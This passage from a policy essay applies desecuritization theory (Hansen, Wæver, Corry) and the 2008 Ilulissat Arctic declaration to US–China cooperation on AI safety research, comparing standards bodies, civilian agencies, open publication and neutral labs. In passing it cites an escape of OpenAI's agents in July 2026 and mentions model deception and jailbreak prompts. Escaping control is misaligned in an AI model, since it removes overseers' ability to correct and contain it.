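Hansen also sorted other scholars' uses of the term "desecuritization" into four forms. The forms are ideal types, so a real case may combine several.

In *change through stabilization*, officials stop describing an issue in security terms even though the larger conflict continues. The model is détente, the easing of tension between the Cold War blocs. Wæver describes how West German leaders tried to stabilize the existing order in Eastern Europe in order to eventually overcome it. Communist governments that felt safer would have less excuse to treat every contact with the West as a danger.

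For AI, the two governments could keep their export controls and military programs but agree that engineers need no security clearance for work such as comparing ways to estimate the error in a test score. Détente also required each side to feel that the other recognized its position. Washington would have to accept that China will have advanced AI, and both governments would have to work with institutions whose politics they dislike. Critics of détente objected to this kind of accommodation because it stabilized governments they considered illegitimate.

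*Replacement* means that one threat leaves the security agenda while another joins it. In the 2000s, Turkey's relations with Syria and Iran stopped being a security issue while northern Iraq was becoming one. Some theorists, following the German jurist Carl Schmitt, think that a political community always needs an enemy. If they are right, every desecuritization is a replacement. For AI, the obvious option is to treat terrorists as the threat instead of the rival, but that would give much of the work to police and intelligence agencies.

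Hansen discusses a gentler kind of replacement, based on Wæver's claim that the European Union treats Europe's own violent past as the danger. The equivalent for AI would be fear of repeating an accident, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. Engineers would have to do most of the work to prevent a repeat, so this fear would leave them more control than fear of terrorists would. The fear might not last, though, and the Chinese government could dismiss that summer's accidents as an American problem.

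*Rearticulation* means settling the grievance behind the fear. Denmark fought two wars over its southern border in the 19th century, but after a referendum in 1920 and later policies toward the minorities on both sides, hardly anyone argues about the border. If officials refuse joint AI tests because the tests would leak secrets, sealed hardware that releases only a score could remove the objection, to the extent that safety can be technically separated from capability. But no settlement is final. For example, a test that reveals nothing important about today's models might reveal a lot about their successors.

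In *silencing*, an issue drops out of both the security debate and public debate. Hansen's example comes from Megan MacKenzie's study of Sierra Leone after its civil war. International agencies and their local partners described female fighters as victims and camp followers. Male fighters, who might restart the war, received money to help them return to civilian life, and the women lost out. AI safety research could be silenced in the same way. If only tests for hacking and weapons count as security, work on why models deceive their users could lose staff and money without anyone deciding to end it.

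Stabilization is the form the two governments could begin now, because it requires neither an end to their rivalry nor new technology. It is also easy to reverse, since the conflict remains. Rearticulation would last longer, but it depends on hardware both sides trust, which doesn't exist yet.

### Risk instead of threat

Governments can also stay concerned about a danger but approach it through riskification. Corry uses this term in *Securitisation and 'riskification'* (2012) for an approach that focuses on the conditions that make harm possible rather than on its direct causes.

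Suppose criminals use an AI model to shut down a hospital. The criminals are the direct cause. The conditions that allowed the attack include unpatched software, a model with weak safeguards and the lack of any duty to report earlier near misses. A government can treat the criminals as enemies, but it can improve the conditions only by changing how its own hospitals and companies behave. That work has no end point, because there is no enemy to defeat. Corry therefore calls riskification a "second-order" security politics that favors long-term precaution.

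Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells credit Corry with identifying three changes that follow. Security no longer requires a threat to survival, it stops crowding out social and economic concerns, and long-term planning replaces the emergency. They also adapt a comparison by Mark Rhinard and colleagues, which the hospital example makes more concrete:

| | Threat | Risk | Ordinary politics |
|---|---|---|---|
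| What officials describe | Direct harm that endangers survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | Something they can measure and adjust |
| What they aim for | Defense against an outside threat | Better governance and more resilience | The most benefit, through trade-offs |
| What they can justify | Secrecy and exceptional measures | Precautions, including safety margins | Giving up some of one good for another |
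| After the hospital attack | Classify the method and pursue the group | Test models, patch software and keep backups | Weigh the cost of more testing against the damage it would prevent |

An example with invented numbers shows the difference between risk and ordinary politics. Suppose officials will accept one serious attack every ten years, and engineers think their estimates could be too low by a factor of five. Under the logic of risk, officials add a fivefold safety margin and demand an estimated rate of no more than one attack in fifty years. Under ordinary politics, they would ask whether extra testing to lower the rate further is worth the money. If each attack costs $500 million, going from one in fifty years to one in a hundred saves $500 million × (0.02 − 0.01), or $5 million a year. They would pay for the testing only if it cost less than that, a calculation they would not do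 if they thought national survival was at stake.

### A way out of security, or a milder form of it

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells propose using risk management as a halfway stage. Governments would first stop describing AI as a threat and start managing its risks, and would later handle those risks through ordinary policy. They say this requires countries to trust one another, manage risks in transparent and standardized ways, and update their rules quickly without emergency powers.

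The proposal is sensible but somewhat circular, because managing risks together is supposed to build trust between rivals, but they need trust to begin. It also conflicts with some ambitious plans for AI safety. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think that a system to register, monitor and control all AI above a certain capability would probably require governments to securitize AI first, so its supporters can't count on ordinary politics to create it. Joint safety research needs much less, since two laboratories can compare their tests without anyone controlling every model.

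Scholars disagree on whether riskification takes an issue out of the security domain. Corry argues that it is distinct from securitization, with its own advantages and dangers. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells call it "risk-based securitization" and warn that people may come to feel insecure all the time, accept insecurity as normal and begin to police themselves. For example, a scientist who drops a Chinese co-author before anyone objects is already self-policing.

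Mild language can also hide harsh practice. In Hansen's example, politicians avoid calling immigrants a threat and say it would be better to help them "in their own environments", while border officials still treat them as a threat. American research security works similarly when universities assess the "risk" of a foreign partner but give little attention to the project.

Riskification takes safety work out of the security domain only if officials treat the AI system, rather than the foreigner, as the risk. A Chinese engineer who knows how the system fails is then useful. If officials treat the engineer as the risk, they vet foreigners even without an emergency. That vetting may be harder to end than a ban because it isn't tied to a crisis that could pass.

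### A precedent from the Arctic

In August 2007 a Russian expedition planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole. Newspapers and academics predicted a scramble for Arctic oil and a new cold war. Denmark's foreign minister, Per Stig Møller, woke one morning "soaked in perspiration with the head full of Russian submarines" and invited the five countries around the Arctic Ocean to a meeting in Ilulissat, Greenland. In May 2008 the five countries declared that they would settle their claims under the law of the sea.

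Under the law of the sea, a country has rights to the seabed within 200 nautical miles of its coast. To claim more, it must submit measurements showing that its continental shelf extends farther, which an international commission checks. The dispute became about the geology of underwater ridges. The United States signed the declaration without having ratified the law of the sea treaty, so a country can accept a technical procedure without joining the institution behind it.

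Jacobsen and Strandsbjerg (2017), in *Desecuritization as Displacement of Controversy*, regard the declaration as a successful case of preemptive desecuritization, which they think worked because a procedure already existed. They also argue that it moved the controversy instead of ending it. The five governments had not involved the Inuit in drafting the declaration, and the Inuit, who travel and hunt on sea ice that the law treats as water, challenged the states' right to divide the region among themselves. The arrangement could also break down, because the commission can't settle overlapping claims, and Denmark, Russia and Canada all have large ones.

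It has held up fairly well since. In 2022 the other members of the Arctic Council, the region's main forum, suspended their work with Russia over its invasion of Ukraine. But the commission kept examining data, and in February 2023 it accepted most of Russia's claim.

AI safety has no procedure as widely accepted as the law of the sea, and governments warned about AI more quickly than Arctic governments did about the Arctic. The Arctic precedent is most useful for subjects that no security agency has yet claimed, such as a standard form for describing AI accidents.

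### Where the work could happen

A standards body is AI's closest equivalent to the Arctic commission. The two main international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, set up a joint committee on AI in 2017. The committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018, and an American organization runs its secretariat. It has since published standards on managing AI risks, so this design is already in use, though more for agreeing on procedures and definitions than for research.

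National standards bodies have to agree on each text, and American export officials have to let American engineers take part. After the Commerce Department restricted exports to Huawei in 2019, some American companies held back in standards meetings that Huawei attended because they weren't sure what they could legally say. The department wrote an exception for standards work in 2020 and later extended it to other organizations on its Entity List. It did this to protect American influence over standards, without claiming that Huawei had become harmless. A similar exception for specified safety tests would be a small change to an existing rule. But the department could withdraw it just as easily, and standards typically take about three years to write, which is slow for a field that changes as quickly as AI.

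A civilian government agency could move faster and do actual testing. It would need approval from its minister and the White House on the American side, and from the Party leadership on the Chinese side. A minister can quickly reverse such an arrangement, as the 2025 change to the American safety institute's mandate shows. A civilian host also does not guarantee technical work, since trade officials run the 2026 dialogue.

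Scientists could limit themselves to research that they intend to publish. This approach needs the least consent from the government, which only has to leave them alone. In 1985, during the Cold War, President Reagan directed that the results of basic and applied research should stay unrestricted as far as possible, and that the government should classify federally funded research if national security required control over it. American export rules still generally exempt published information.

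Most AI safety cooperation between Americans and Chinese has worked this way, which makes it the best-tested design. It doesn't depend on a treaty that could lapse, but officials can undermine it through visa restrictions and conditions on funding, as they have since 2018. It also excludes tests of unreleased models, because only the companies can permit them.

A third country could host the work. In 1972, scientific organizations from twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, founded the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna to study shared problems such as energy and pollution. Its members were academies and similar bodies rather than governments, which made it easier for their scientists to work together. Even so, the Reagan administration ended American government funding in the early 1980s, and the National Academy of Sciences withdrew.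 Another American academy took over the American membership with private money, and the institute survived.

AI safety researchers have met in neutral places, including Venice and Singapore, but they have no permanent neutral laboratory. The host country of such a laboratory would have to issue visas, and the United States and China would both have to let their scientists travel. American export law can still apply to controlled software and chips in another country, so a laboratory in Singapore would need American permission for some of its equipment. China would worry that the United States could withdraw that permission.

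Finally, the governments could agree on a short list of topics. The American and Chinese nuclear laboratories used such a list in the 1990s, and the renewed science agreement also limits its subjects. Every agency with a veto has to accept the list, so it tends to leave out whatever the specialists most want to discuss. A scandal can also end the arrangement, as one did for the nuclear laboratories.

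A better list would approve categories of projects for several years at a time. If it included methods of detecting leaked test questions, for example, engineers could start such projects without asking for permission each time, and an agency that wanted to remove the topic would have to give its reasons in writing. The US and Chinese governments have not announced a list like this for AI safety research.

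These designs protect against different dangers, so it makes sense to combine them. Research published under a standards exception would probably survive a change of minister. A government laboratory could do more sensitive work but would close in the next crisis. For work that reveals little sensitive information, the standards exception is the better choice because it is more likely to last, even though it is less ambitious.

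### Objections and replies

Announcing that safety research is "not security" may lead people to see it as a security issue. For example, a senator who had never thought about joint tests of AI reliability might wonder why the administration needed to exempt them. Hansen notes that nobody can desecuritize an issue by saying "I hereby declare this issue to no longer be a threat", because the sentence still uses the language of security. Wæver argues that people leave a security problem behind only by moving away from such terms.

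The Arctic case suggests that the warning is too strong. Møller said publicly that the declaration had "killed all the myths" of a race to the North Pole, and leading pessimists later changed their minds. But Møller could point to a procedure that addressed the fear. Officials who have no such procedure for AI should change the rule first and say little about it.

The objection about money is harder to answer. The Copenhagen School itself accepts that a security label mobilizes resources, and the women in Sierra Leone suffered from not having one. Britain's AI institute set up its alignment fund after adding "security" to its name. If safety research became an ordinary subject, it would have to compete with every other science for funding.

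Routine status can also protect funding. Hansen imagines an affordable cure for HIV/AIDS turning the disease into a technical matter for health officials, who keep their budget partly because politicians stop arguing about it. Aviation safety in the United States has steady funding, some of it from taxes on airline tickets, although few people consider a plane crash a threat to national survival. A small fee on the largest AI developers could provide steady funding for safety research. Without such a source, scientists would risk losing money for their work if they gave up the security label.

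Some safety findings are dangerous to publish, such as a prompt that reliably gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. This is a good reason to restrict the prompt, but not the whole subject. Software security already handles such cases by delaying publication. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. Delay works less well for open-weight models already in circulation. Scientists would have to keep some findings about those models secret for much longer, and someone with knowledge of weapons would have to decide which ones. Security officials will therefore keep a role in safety research under any of these designs.

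The remaining objection is that quiet technical work can hide a choice that people ought to debate. Hansen suggests that treating an issue as purely technical could serve as a "strategic time-out" when public attention would only revive the sense of threat. But she points to communist Yugoslavia, which suppressed discussion of the massacres that Serbs and Croats committed in the Second World War. That silence may have made it easier for nationalists to use the massacres to spread fear when they brought them up again around 1990.

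An American–Chinese safety project also involves choices of this kind. If the engineers agree on a common test of "safe" answers, they may have to decide whether political censorship counts as safety. Chinese dissidents and American voters have an interest in that decision, but neither group would take part in it.

Securitization hides such choices at least as well, because it lets officials withhold the information people would need to object. This is a reason to prefer ordinary politics to silence, even if it draws more attention. Governments could publish the list of permitted topics with their reasons and schedule a review every few years. Legislators and the public could debate the list at each review, and engineers could continue their work between reviews.
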